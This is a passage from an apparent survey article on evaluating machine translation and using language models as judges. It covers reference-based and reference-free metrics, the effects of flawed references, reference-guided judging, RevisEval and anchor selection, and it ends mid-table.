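| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
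| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |

The best language models beat the older metrics at ranking systems, but on single segments the top three were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare words by meaning, while chrF counts shared runs of characters. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

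Ties may explain part of the language models' low segment scores. The organisers included a control metric that saw only the source, so it gave every translation of a text the same score. It got 0.193 on single segments, which means annotators tied about 19% of the pairs. Random scores without ties would get half of the remaining 81% right, or about 0.40. Claude 4 got only 0.352, although it was among the best at ranking systems. It is unlikely to be worse than random at judging paragraphs, so it probably gave many translations the same round number. The low segment scores are therefore weak evidence that the language models needed a reference.

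TASER and MetricX allow a better comparison because each competed both with and without a human reference. The reference improved all four of their results. However, some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, which makes the metrics less reliable for judging those systems. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems likely to have been tuned this way, MetricX scored 0.749 at ranking the rest with a reference and 0.747 without one. TASER scored 0.840 with a reference and 0.836 without. The reference therefore made almost no difference to how well these two evaluators ranked systems, though it did help them score single segments in the full data. It mattered much more for the older metrics. On the reduced set, COMET-22, which uses a reference, still scored 0.770, compared with 0.551 for COMETKiwi, which does not.

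The quality of the reference mattered too. In five language pairs, human raters put the reference alone in the top group, ahead of every system. In three others, it placed around the middle. The reference-based metrics YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and BERTScore were each about 0.15 lower in ranking accuracy on those three pairs than on the other five. The languages also differ, which complicates the comparison a little. But some small language models that used no reference gained up to 0.20 on the three pairs, perhaps because these included widely used languages such as Russian and Chinese. That makes it harder to attribute the reference-based metrics' drop to difficult languages.

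More recent work also favours judges that need no reference. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics at ranking translation systems.

### REBEAL: what happens when the reference is wrong

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, argue that human references are no longer the best translations available. They looked at WMT's MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024, in which annotators had rated the references alongside the systems. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it came first in none of three:

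| 2024 language pair | Rank of the human reference |
|---|---|
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 |

Three language pairs are weak support for a general claim, and in WMT25 the reference was still the only top-ranked translation in five pairs. A safer conclusion is that an evaluator can no longer assume the reference is better than the output.

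Kim and colleagues also report that between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error. In the 2022 English-to-Chinese data, the reference ranked first even though 86% of its segments had an error, so these error rates don't show that the systems were better.

The main experiment tested whether metrics respond to bad references. It used 705 segments each for translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Kim and colleagues kept the translation fixed and damaged the reference in one of seven ways, for example by adding typos, inserting an unrelated sentence, reversing a negation or replacing names. They then counted how often the translation scored higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one, which should almost never happen with a good metric.

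| Metric | Average over seven kinds of damage | Names replaced | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 15% | 98% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 15% | 95% | 0% |
| XCOMET | 8% | 27% | 12% |
| MetricX-24 | 7% | 23% | 14% |

XCOMET is a hybrid like MetricX, from the same family as COMET.

XCOMET and MetricX gave the reference with replaced names a higher score in only about a quarter of cases, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects a replaced name is too strong for these two. With the fewest names replaced, the rates rose to 38% for XCOMET and 30% for MetricX. These higher rates matter because most real references with a name error have only one.

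Replacing the names in the references unexpectedly raised chrF by 43 points out of 100 on average. If the reference changes from "Vicente Siso's painting" to "Pablo Picasso's painting" and the translation still has Siso, the two texts should share fewer characters. The increase was also largest when the fewest names changed. GPT-5.5, which made the replacements, may also have reworded the references in a way that brought them closer to the translations. If so, the experiment makes metrics look worse at handling wrong names than they are.

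Replacing names also changed the order of up to 8 of 36 system pairs under chrF, and of 1 to 3 under XCOMET and MetricX. Real references would change the order of fewer pairs, since only some of them contain such errors.

Kim and colleagues also tested references with natural errors, using two human translations of the same German test set. They scored error-free segments of one translation against the other. XCOMET's average score fell from 0.961 when the reference was clean to 0.910 when it had errors. But the average from COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the segments with flawed references were probably harder to score.

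### The argument for checking the source

Even a correct reference can be too narrow. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) gives the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. If the reference translation makes it Mohan's, a metric that compares translations only with the reference may penalise one that keeps the ambiguity, and may reward one that makes the same unsupported choice.

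Gain and colleagues argue that a translation is adequate if it preserves the meaning of the source. Agreement with a reference is indirect evidence of this, and it is reliable only to the extent that the reference preserves that meaning. They accept that references can help, but want the source to take priority when the two conflict.

Giving a metric the source does not guarantee this. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated one:

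| Metric | Original score | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| XCOMET | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

Replacing the source with a wrong one hardly changed COMET's scores, so in practice COMET mostly measures agreement with the reference. Replacing either the source or the reference strongly affected XCOMET and MetricX scores. For translations out of English, the two replacements affected MetricX about equally.

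The test is artificial, because real references are rarely unrelated to the source. It shows how much weight a metric gives each input, but not whether the metric can use the source to catch a subtle mistake in the reference. Relying heavily on the reference can also improve a metric's agreement with human ratings when the references are good. Gain and colleagues reply that high average agreement can hide failures on omissions, names and negations, where the source is decisive.

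### Building references from machine output

If systems now translate as well as people, an evaluator could use their best output as the reference. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 language pairs in WMT's 2026 contest. Ten of those pairs had no human reference. Seven models, most of them with several prompts, translated 3,277 documents. Reference-free metrics scored the candidates, and a program chose one per document. The first version chose the candidate with the best average rank under MetricX and COMETKiwi.

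A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Nine of the flags were errors in which the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. In the rest, the metrics had scored fluent text in a related or regional language above a translation into the requested language.

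Kanojia and colleagues fixed this with a penalty. They standardised each candidate's MetricX score z, so that higher was better, and computed

F = z − 3p

where p is the identifier's confidence that the candidate is in the wrong language, or 0 if the language is right. The number of flagged documents dropped to zero.

Even with the penalty, the metric was still not good at choosing between translations in the right language. On human-rated data from 2025, the three metrics tested matched human preferences on only 56% to 58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This weakness lowered the quality of some finished references. People rated them within two points of the strongest systems on the 100-point scale when the program had chosen output from a leading general-purpose model, but 14 to 17 points behind when it had chosen output from a specialised open translation model.

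Even so, scores against the references ranked systems well. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF against each kind of reference, using 1,363 segments that also had a human translation. Both rankings put about 91% of system pairs in the same order as human ratings did. As with BLEU, many errors on single texts probably averaged out.

The chrF scores were biased toward GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the references. It got the highest chrF score of any system, although human raters placed it eighth. Overall agreement with the human raters was still high because the bias affected only a few of the 435 possible pairs of systems, but an evaluator using chrF to choose the best system would have picked the wrong one.

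### When a reference penalises improvement

Flawed references can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of the references contain a mistake, and a metric counts how often a system agrees with the reference. A perfect system scores 90%. A second system that repeats half of those mistakes and gets everything else right scores 95%, so it ranks above the perfect system even though its true accuracy is 95%.

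This does not happen with every weak system. A system whose mistakes differ from the reference's loses points for them, so a flawed reference can still separate good systems from bad ones. The risk is greatest when the systems are close in quality and some share the reference's tendencies, as GPT-5.5 did.

The evidence for keeping references is strongest for scoring single segments, where they helped both TASER and MetricX in WMT25. The same evidence suggests that a good judge can rank strong systems almost as well without a reference. But quality estimation can miss serious errors, as the wrong-language translations show. An evaluator who drops the reference needs other checks, such as language identification and some human ratings.

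Kim and colleagues suggest reporting a reference-based score next to a reference-free score from the same model family. A large gap between the two can reveal a bad reference, but only for some kinds of errors. With XCOMET, the gap detected untranslated text and unrelated sentences well, but it detected replaced names only at about the level of chance.

For the 2026 metrics contest, WMT (2026) planned to use edited machine translations and automatically selected ones as references, instead of translations written from scratch. Editing can fix errors, but the edited reference may keep the phrasing of the system that produced the draft and so favour that system. Each reference in the test data is labelled as human, post-edited or automatically generated, so researchers can check for such effects.

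## Showing a reference answer to a language-model judge

In WMT25, a strong judge ranked translation systems almost as well without a reference as with one, probably because the source text determines what a translation should mean. For tasks without a source text, such as answering a history question or writing a story, evaluators often paste a reference answer into the judge's prompt. This works well when the question has one right answer, but it can make the judge worse on open-ended tasks, even if the reference is good.

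### What the judge reads and decides

A reference-guided prompt contains the question, the reference, the response and instructions for using the reference. For short factual questions, the usual template is the one OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, which *Judging Against the Reference* reprints. The judge only has to decide whether the answer agrees with the reference. The template gives examples of SimpleQA's three grades and rules for awkward cases. If the reference is "120k", the judge should accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k. If the reference gives both the number and the title of a television episode, the answer needs only one of them.

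Open-ended requests need a different instruction. MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions from 2023, has a prompt for choosing the better of two responses based on helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and other factors. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints versions with and without a reference. The version with one describes it as "a reliable reference answer" and instructs the judge to begin by comparing both responses with it. With similar prompts, the judge rates a single response from 1 to 5. In these prompts, agreement with the reference is only evidence of quality, and the judge must decide how much a difference should count.

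### The case for a reference

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who built MT-Bench, found that a wrong solution in a response could mislead GPT-4 as a judge, even on maths problems it solved correctly when asked separately. They therefore had GPT-4 solve each problem first, without seeing the responses, and put that solution into the grading prompt as a reference. In a small test on maths questions, GPT-4's failure rate as a judge fell from 70% to 15%.

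Judging without a reference answer only works if the judge can solve the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' grades with correct-or-incorrect labels that people gave to 1,200 model responses. Judges did much worse on questions they had failed to answer themselves, even when their average over all questions looked good. Without a reference, a judge may accept a confident wrong answer. The paper recommends giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. With good references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

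A reference can also make a judge's verdicts more consistent. Swapping the order of two responses in the prompt should not change which one the judge prefers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the swap changed GPT-4's verdict on 10.3% of MT-Bench pairs without a reference and 6.5% with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 49.1% and 22.8%. On AlpacaFarm, a more open-ended set of requests, the reference did not make GPT-4 more consistent.

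How much a reference helps seems to depend on how many good answers the task has. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate outputs on four tasks, with and without a human reference, and compared its ratings with people's. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Task | No reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, Chinese to English | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Describing data in words | 0.38 | 0.37 |
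| Story endings | 0.24 | 0.18 |

A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained as a judge did far worse on stories with a reference, falling from 0.26 to 0.09.

The same pattern appears when GPT-4's own answer is the reference. On LLMBar, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 72.6% to 79.9%. Zhang and colleagues note that these instructions usually have a single right response. On AlpacaFarm, agreement fell from 70.9% to 67.7%.

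### A correct summary that makes the judge worse

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how a reference affects a judge that is looking for errors. They used FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people had labelled each sentence as factually right or wrong. A human-written summary of each article served as the reference. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to list the errors in each machine-written summary. Its prompt included the article, the reference, both or neither, and was otherwise the same.

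The test had 320 sentences with an error and 312 without. Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge sees besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
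| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither text. Adding the reference to the article more than doubled the false alarms and removed most of the article's benefit. Two repeat runs with both texts gave 0.619 and 0.627, so this was not due to random variation in sampling.

Kumar and colleagues think the judge treats whatever the reference leaves out as unsupported. Suppose an article about a factory fire reports that three workers went to hospital and that police closed a nearby road, and the reference mentions only the workers. A summary that mentions the road closure is accurate, but a judge that checks it against the reference flags the closure as unsupported.

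That explains the result for the reference alone, but a judge with both texts could still have found the road in the article. If it accepted every sentence that either text supported, adding a reference could not increase the false alarms. The increase suggests that the judge partly stopped checking the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article for the right passage, but did not measure this. Telling the judge in the prompt that the reference is only one acceptable summary might also reduce false alarms.

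Another of their experiments supports the idea that a judge flags whatever is missing from the text it is given. The experiment used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. The judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer when given the right passages, 12.4 when given none, and 20.9 when given passages that belonged to a different question.

The summary result comes from one collection and one judge, and all three authors work at a company, Hosho. Nobody checked the scoring by hand. The judge wrote its complaints as free text, and a small language model decided which sentences they referred to. A complaint counted if the judge raised it in any of three runs, which inflates the false alarms in every condition. But Kumar and colleagues scored all four conditions the same way, and the difference between 31% and 70% is too large to be explained by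 details of the scoring. They had also predicted both reference results before running those conditions, though they recorded the predictions only in a private repository.

Zhang and colleagues saw no such harm on summaries, where a human reference slightly improved GPT-4's ratings. But their judge rated whole summaries, on fluency and coherence as well as factual consistency, and an unfamiliar detail may have little effect on an overall rating. The harm may be mostly limited to judges that look for factual errors.

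The reference helped Gemini much more than a background text did on questions with one right answer. Kumar and colleagues used 500 questions from HaluEval, each with a correct answer and a false one. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge had only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also had a background text, and 0.919 when it had the reference instead. Part of the gain arose because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise, and the judge wrongly flagged only 4% of correct answers. It also caught slightly more of the false answers, 88% compared with 85% with the background text. This run was exploratory, but two repeats gave nearly the same figures.

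### The source as an alternative

For finding errors in summaries, then, it is better to show the judge the source than a reference. In these tests, showing the source also mattered more than the choice of judge. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 claims to three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the source documents and from 0.775 to 0.795 with them.

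The judge rarely needs the whole source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Gemini found 93% of the errors when given all the passages and 91% when given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about a tenth of the text. The shorter text led to slightly more false alarms. Spelling out what counts as an error, as a rubric does, removed more false alarms than any other change to the prompt.

False alarms do more harm when a system revises its answers in response to them. In another experiment, models revised 1,080 responses to prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. Feedback from a judge that had not seen the requirements lowered the share met from 84% to 70%, while telling the models to revise without feedback raised it to 87%. In more than half of the cases where revising on the judge's feedback broke a requirement, the judge had wrongly complained about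 that requirement. That judge had no reference, but a reference that doubles a judge's false alarms could plausibly have the same effect.

### When the judge knows a different answer

A reference can also have too little influence. *Judging Against the Reference* tested thirteen judges on questions from four datasets. The researchers replaced each reference with a false one. For example, when a question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced "Shere Khan" with "Bing Russell". They also prepared two responses to each question, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. A judge that follows the template should accept whichever response matches the reference in its prompt.

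The largest drops came on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a randomly chosen answer of the same type. The two right-hand columns show how often each judge accepted each response when the judge was given the false reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the matching response | Accepts the true response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
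| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every response, so its 49.8% does not reflect guessing. It usually rejected both the true response, which did not match the reference, and the false response, which did. In effect, a response had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge to be accepted. Qwen-2.5 72B accepted the true response more often than the one that matched the reference, so it had largely replaced the reference answer with its own.

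Other results in the paper also point to a conflict with the judge's knowledge. When the researchers chose a false reference that matched the judge's own mistaken answer, accuracy hardly changed. The drop was larger when the false reference named a famous person and smaller for facts that change quickly, where models' knowledge is probably less firm.

Telling GPT-4o to grade by the reference alone helped only a little, reducing its drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before answering increased the drop to 66.2 points. In the *Jungle Book* case, GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect and that Shere Khan was the right answer, then failed the response for repeating the reference's mistake.

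The paper concludes that greater model capacity does not remove the problem. Its data support this for models without built-in reasoning. On SciQ, Qwen-2.5 7B lost 42 points and the 72B version lost 58. But GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the failure is a fundamental limitation of current judges. Built-in reasoning seems to make a large difference. Qwen-3 30B lost 49 points in its ordinary version and 14 in its reasoning version. Size also helped among the reasoning versions, where the 4B model lost 40 points. Judges stronger than GPT-5 now exist and may follow references at least as well, but many evaluations still use smaller, cheaper judges.

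An evaluator might want a judge to overrule an absurd reference, since benchmarks contain plenty of wrong ones. But these judges return only a grade, so the evaluator sees a failed answer and no objection. The random swaps also exaggerate the practical risk, because real mistakes in references are usually more believable. With plausible false references, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5's from 99.4% to 98.1%.

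When a question has several good answers, a judge that grades by its own answer has the same fault as a single stored reference, and the evaluator cannot see that answer. Kumar and colleagues found a hint of this on HaluEval. Gemini flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

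Prior knowledge is a likely reason why Gemini relied too much on the reference for news summaries while GPT-4o often overruled it on science questions. Training gives a model a firm answer to many science questions, but not to the question of which details of a particular fire belong in a summary.

### Writing a reference to fit the response

If a reference misleads the judge because its content is different from the response's but equally good, one remedy is to use a reference that resembles the response. To check whether resemblance matters, Zhang and colleagues first used BERTScore to pick whichever of two MT-Bench responses was closer to GPT-4's own answer. These picks matched human preferences more often when the responses were similar to that answer.

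Their method, RevisEval, writes a new reference for every response:

1. A language model receives the request, the response and the criteria, and improves the response. If the response is already good enough, the model returns it unchanged.
2. A judge compares the response with the improved version and rates it.

To compare two responses, the method picks one at random and has a model rewrite it into an improved version, using the other as a source of ideas. This improved version serves as the reference. Because the reference starts from a response, the method can handle answers that differ in meaning. For example, a reply that accepts an invitation to the movies gets a reference that also accepts.

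In one example, the task was to continue a story about a two-year-old eating an apple. In the response, the boy brought apples from class and dropped them, while in the human reference he choked at a party. People gave the response a score of 3.8. GPT-4 gave it 1 both without a reference and with the human reference, but 3 when the reference was a tidier version of the response's events.

The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on three sets of requests.

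| Test set | No reference | GPT-4's own answer as reference | RevisEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

These gains are modest. AlpacaFarm has only 501 pairs, so a two-point improvement could easily be chance. The gain on LLMBar is larger, but an ordinary reference did just as well there. On story endings, RevisEval's correlation with human ratings was 0.25, compared with 0.24 without a reference and 0.18 with a human one, so its main benefit there was avoiding the harm done by the human reference. RevisEval's rewritten references helped older metrics more. ROUGE's rank correlation with human ratings of stories rose from 0.02 with human references to 0.17 with rewritten ones.

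The main risk is that the reference repeats the response's mistakes. If the rewriting model misses a false claim, the claim stays in the reference, and the judge finds that the two texts agree. This is most likely on questions the model can't answer, where a judge most needs outside help. Zhang and colleagues found that the rewrites were usually better than the originals, with an average correctness of 4.75 out of 5 compared with about 3.2. But GPT-4o gave those ratings, and it may miss the same errors as the rewriting model.

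On JudgeBench, a test of whether judges can spot factual and logical errors, RevisEval raised GPT-4-turbo's overall accuracy from 52.6% to 63.7%, but its accuracy on maths fell from 69.6% to 64.3%. Inherited errors could explain the fall, but it is a difference of about three of 56 pairs and may be noise. The overall gain suggests that GPT-4-turbo often notices a mistake when it has to rewrite the text.

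A stronger rewriting model reduces the risk. When Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, its average agreement with people on the three sets was 65.9% with rewrites by Llama and 70.4% with rewrites by GPT-4. But as with pseudo-references, a stronger model is not always available.

### Control answers in a German law exam

An evaluator can check how a judge uses a reference by including answers that should obviously pass or fail. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues did this in *GPBAM* (2026), a benchmark of 81 practice cases in German public law. Each case asks for a complete legal opinion, and the reference solutions average about 7,000 words. Three judges read the case, the reference and the essay. Each gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the benchmark takes the median and multiplies it by 100. The judges' instructions allow credit for a departure from the reference only if it is legally sound.

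For every case, Zubaer and colleagues also submitted three control answers:

- The reference solution itself scored 100 on all 81 cases.
- The reference solution to a different case scored 0.
- A copy of the case facts scored 0.

The second answer is the most informative of these because it is expert legal writing, correctly structured and full of citations, so a judge that rewarded style or length would have given it some credit. But as Zubaer and colleagues point out, these are easy cases. A judge needs no legal knowledge to recognise a copy of the reference or an answer to the wrong case.

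The judges disagreed more about good essays. The three judges gave Claude Opus 5, the best of the 32 models tested, average scores of 70, 90 and 74. For the four weakest models, their averages differed by less than five points. As a further check, Zubaer and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade 21 essays. It ranked them much as the panel did, with a correlation of 0.85, but its scores rose only about 0.56 points for each one-point rise in the panel's score. It seems to have penalised invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions more heavily than the panel did.

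No human examiner has graded these essays, and different examiners would not all give the same score. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers regraded the same law-exam answers. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

A harder control would be a second expert's solution to each case, written without seeing the first. If the judges gave those solutions an average of 85, the missing 15 points would mostly reflect legitimate differences between experts. Claude Opus 5's overall score was 76, and the existing controls can't show how many of the 24 points it lost were due to mistakes and how many were due to sound arguments missing from the reference.

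## Judging without a reference answer

A judge can also grade a response without a reference answer. This avoids penalizing good responses for differing from a reference that is only one of many good answers. But the judge still has to compare the response with something, which in practice is either the judge's own idea of a good answer or an anchor response, a fixed model's output that the judge compares with every other system's.

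### The judge's own answer as the standard

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe a judge without a reference using a small mathematical model. The judge solves the question itself and accepts a response only if it matches that solution. Suppose the judge finds the right answer with probability c, and the question has k possible answers. The judge then accepts a correct response with probability c. It accepts a wrong response only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers. The probability that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

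AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

A judge that guesses has c = 1/k and an AUC of 0.5, so its grades carry no information. For free text, k is very large and the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2. These values are upper limits because random variation in the scores and mistakes the judge shares with the tested model both lower the AUC.

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet as a judge. It solved only 26.7% of a set of five-option research maths questions itself, so the limit on its AUC was 0.54, and it scored 0.49. It solved 56.7% of the factual questions, which gives a limit of 0.78, and it scored 0.74. The smaller Claude Haiku solved slightly more of the factual questions, 63.3%, but its AUC was only 0.63. In this setting, a judge therefore has to be able to answer questions to grade them well, but that ability is not sufficient.

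These AUCs compare only responses to the same question. When Chen and colleagues pooled all the factual questions, Sonnet's AUC rose to 0.86. A judge can get a high AUC on pooled data just by giving higher scores on easy questions, where more of the responses are right.

The model covers only questions with one right answer. On questions with several, a judge that accepted only its own answer would be too strict, as it would be if it used a single stored reference. But judges without a reference are often too lenient.

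### Too much credit for wrong answers

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested LLM judges' knowledge of a task and how their grades changed when the prompt included a reference answer. Across three languages, judges gave credit to too many wrong answers without a reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, though the usual effect may be much smaller. The changes generally agreed with human grades on a subset of the responses.

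Other experiments found that judges are too lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. The judges' ratings of the same response varied from run to run, and ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong in isolation. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then checked the feedback. Most models accepted nearly all of it, right or wrong. A model's rating on a chatbot leaderboard did not predict how well it rejected bad feedback.

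Showing the judge source material does not always help. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found that judges graded numerical answers about solar cells much worse without a reference answer. Some questions asked for a median across many papers, which a judge can't work out from eight retrieved passages.

This leniency doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' model very well. In that model, a judge almost never accepts a wrong free-text answer, because two independent mistakes rarely coincide. Real judges probably don't solve every question first, and may accept a plausible response unless they notice a fault.

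Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend calibrating a judge on a sample of responses that it also grades with references. If the judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, an evaluator can estimate the true accuracy:

accuracy = (share accepted − f)/(t − f)

For example, if a judge accepts 60% of a system's answers, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.30, the system's accuracy is about 46%. The correction assumes that f is the same for every system, but a stronger system's mistakes may be harder to spot. It also requires trustworthy grades for the sample, and comparing answers with a single reference can't provide them when many answers are good.

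### Every such metric implies a generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general objection. A system that generates text gives each possible output y a score for the input x, then searches for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also uses only the input and the output. So every such metric implies a generator, whose output is

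best(x) = the y with the highest M(x, y)

A developer can search directly for the output that a reference-free metric scores highest, without making the system any better at the task. The metric will probably also give high scores to outputs that resemble this one, and penalise a text that is better than it. The developer can't run the same search with a reference-based metric, because the system doesn't have the reference when it produces its output.

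Deutsch and colleagues tested three metrics of the time. For COMET-QE, a translation metric trained on human ratings, they had an existing system write several translations and kept the one with the highest score. From German to English, the selected translations scored 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 contest. But reference-based metrics often rated translations selected this way as average or worse.

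Another metric, Prism-src, scores a translation by how probable it is under a particular translation model. The German word "Kater" can mean a hangover or a tomcat. Prism-src gave a higher score to a translation saying that a man "has only one powerful cat" (−0.4) than to the human translation, which correctly mentions a hangover (−1.6). It also scored human translations below most systems' output.

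The researchers then took the output each metric scored highest as a pseudo-reference and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. This similarity correlated with the metric's own scores for the systems at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, a summary metric. The researchers conclude that these metrics should be used for diagnosis, not to measure progress.

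The formal argument is weaker than it looks. A person who grades a response without a reference also uses only the input x and the response y, so human grading implies a generator too, but that does not make it useless. The severity of the problem depends on how far a metric's top-scoring output falls short of the best possible one, and this has to be measured for each metric.

The high correlations don't prove a harmful bias either. If the outputs a metric scores highest were excellent, good systems would produce similar ones, and a sound metric would show the same correlations. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high because their output resembled its own. They also had no human ratings of the optimised texts. Their assumption that human text is better was reasonable for the systems of 2019, but in recent translation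 contests people have sometimes rated the human reference below the best systems.

### Optimisation and self-preference in newer judges

The warning about optimisation still applies. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a program repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions and kept a new version only if it scored higher. On maths, where the judge's grades were no better than chance, final accuracy averaged 24% over only two runs, compared with 35% when new versions were kept at random and 36% when they were scored against the correct answers. On factual questions, a better judge never accepted a harmful change, but it rejected 44% of the useful ones. Final accuracy was 83%, no better than the 88% reached by keeping versions at random.

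Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own text, is harder to measure because a model's own answer may really be better. If a judge prefers its own answers 60% of the time and people prefer the same answers 55% of the time, only the extra five points suggest a bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges recognise and favour their own text, and later findings that link this preference to how familiar the text is, whoever wrote it. Deutsch and colleagues predicted something similar. This link also means that choosing a judge from another developer may not remove the bias, because different models often write similar answers to open-ended questions.

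Judges also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that another automatic grader made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three language-model judges repeated the grader's wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors could come from doubtful human labels. The judges were given written criteria, so this does not directly test self-preference, but it suggests that combining judges may help less than one would hope. On the datasets tested, the three judges' combined verdict never beat the best single judge.

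Giving judges a reference answer may reduce self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant sign of it when judges had one. However, that experiment used questions with known answers, where the reference largely determines the grade, so the result may not apply to open-ended requests.

In translation, strong judges without a reference ranked systems almost as well as judges with one, so any such bias was too small to make the rankings much worse. Deutsch and colleagues' objection is most serious when developers optimise for the judge's score, or when the tested systems are better than the judge.

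### Comparing every system with one anchor

Evaluators often ask a judge which of two responses is better, partly because this needs no absolute scale. But M systems form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so judging every pair among 22 systems takes 231 comparisons per prompt. Two popular benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, need fewer because they compare every system with a single anchor model, which takes only 21 comparisons per prompt for 22 systems.

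Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They used 750 prompts, five judges and 22 models, and tried each model as the anchor. They also had each judge compare every pair of models, about 866,000 comparisons in all, and checked how closely each anchor reproduced the resulting ranking. The table shows some results for one judge, DeepSeek-V3, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half the pairs are in the opposite order.

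| Anchor | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking |
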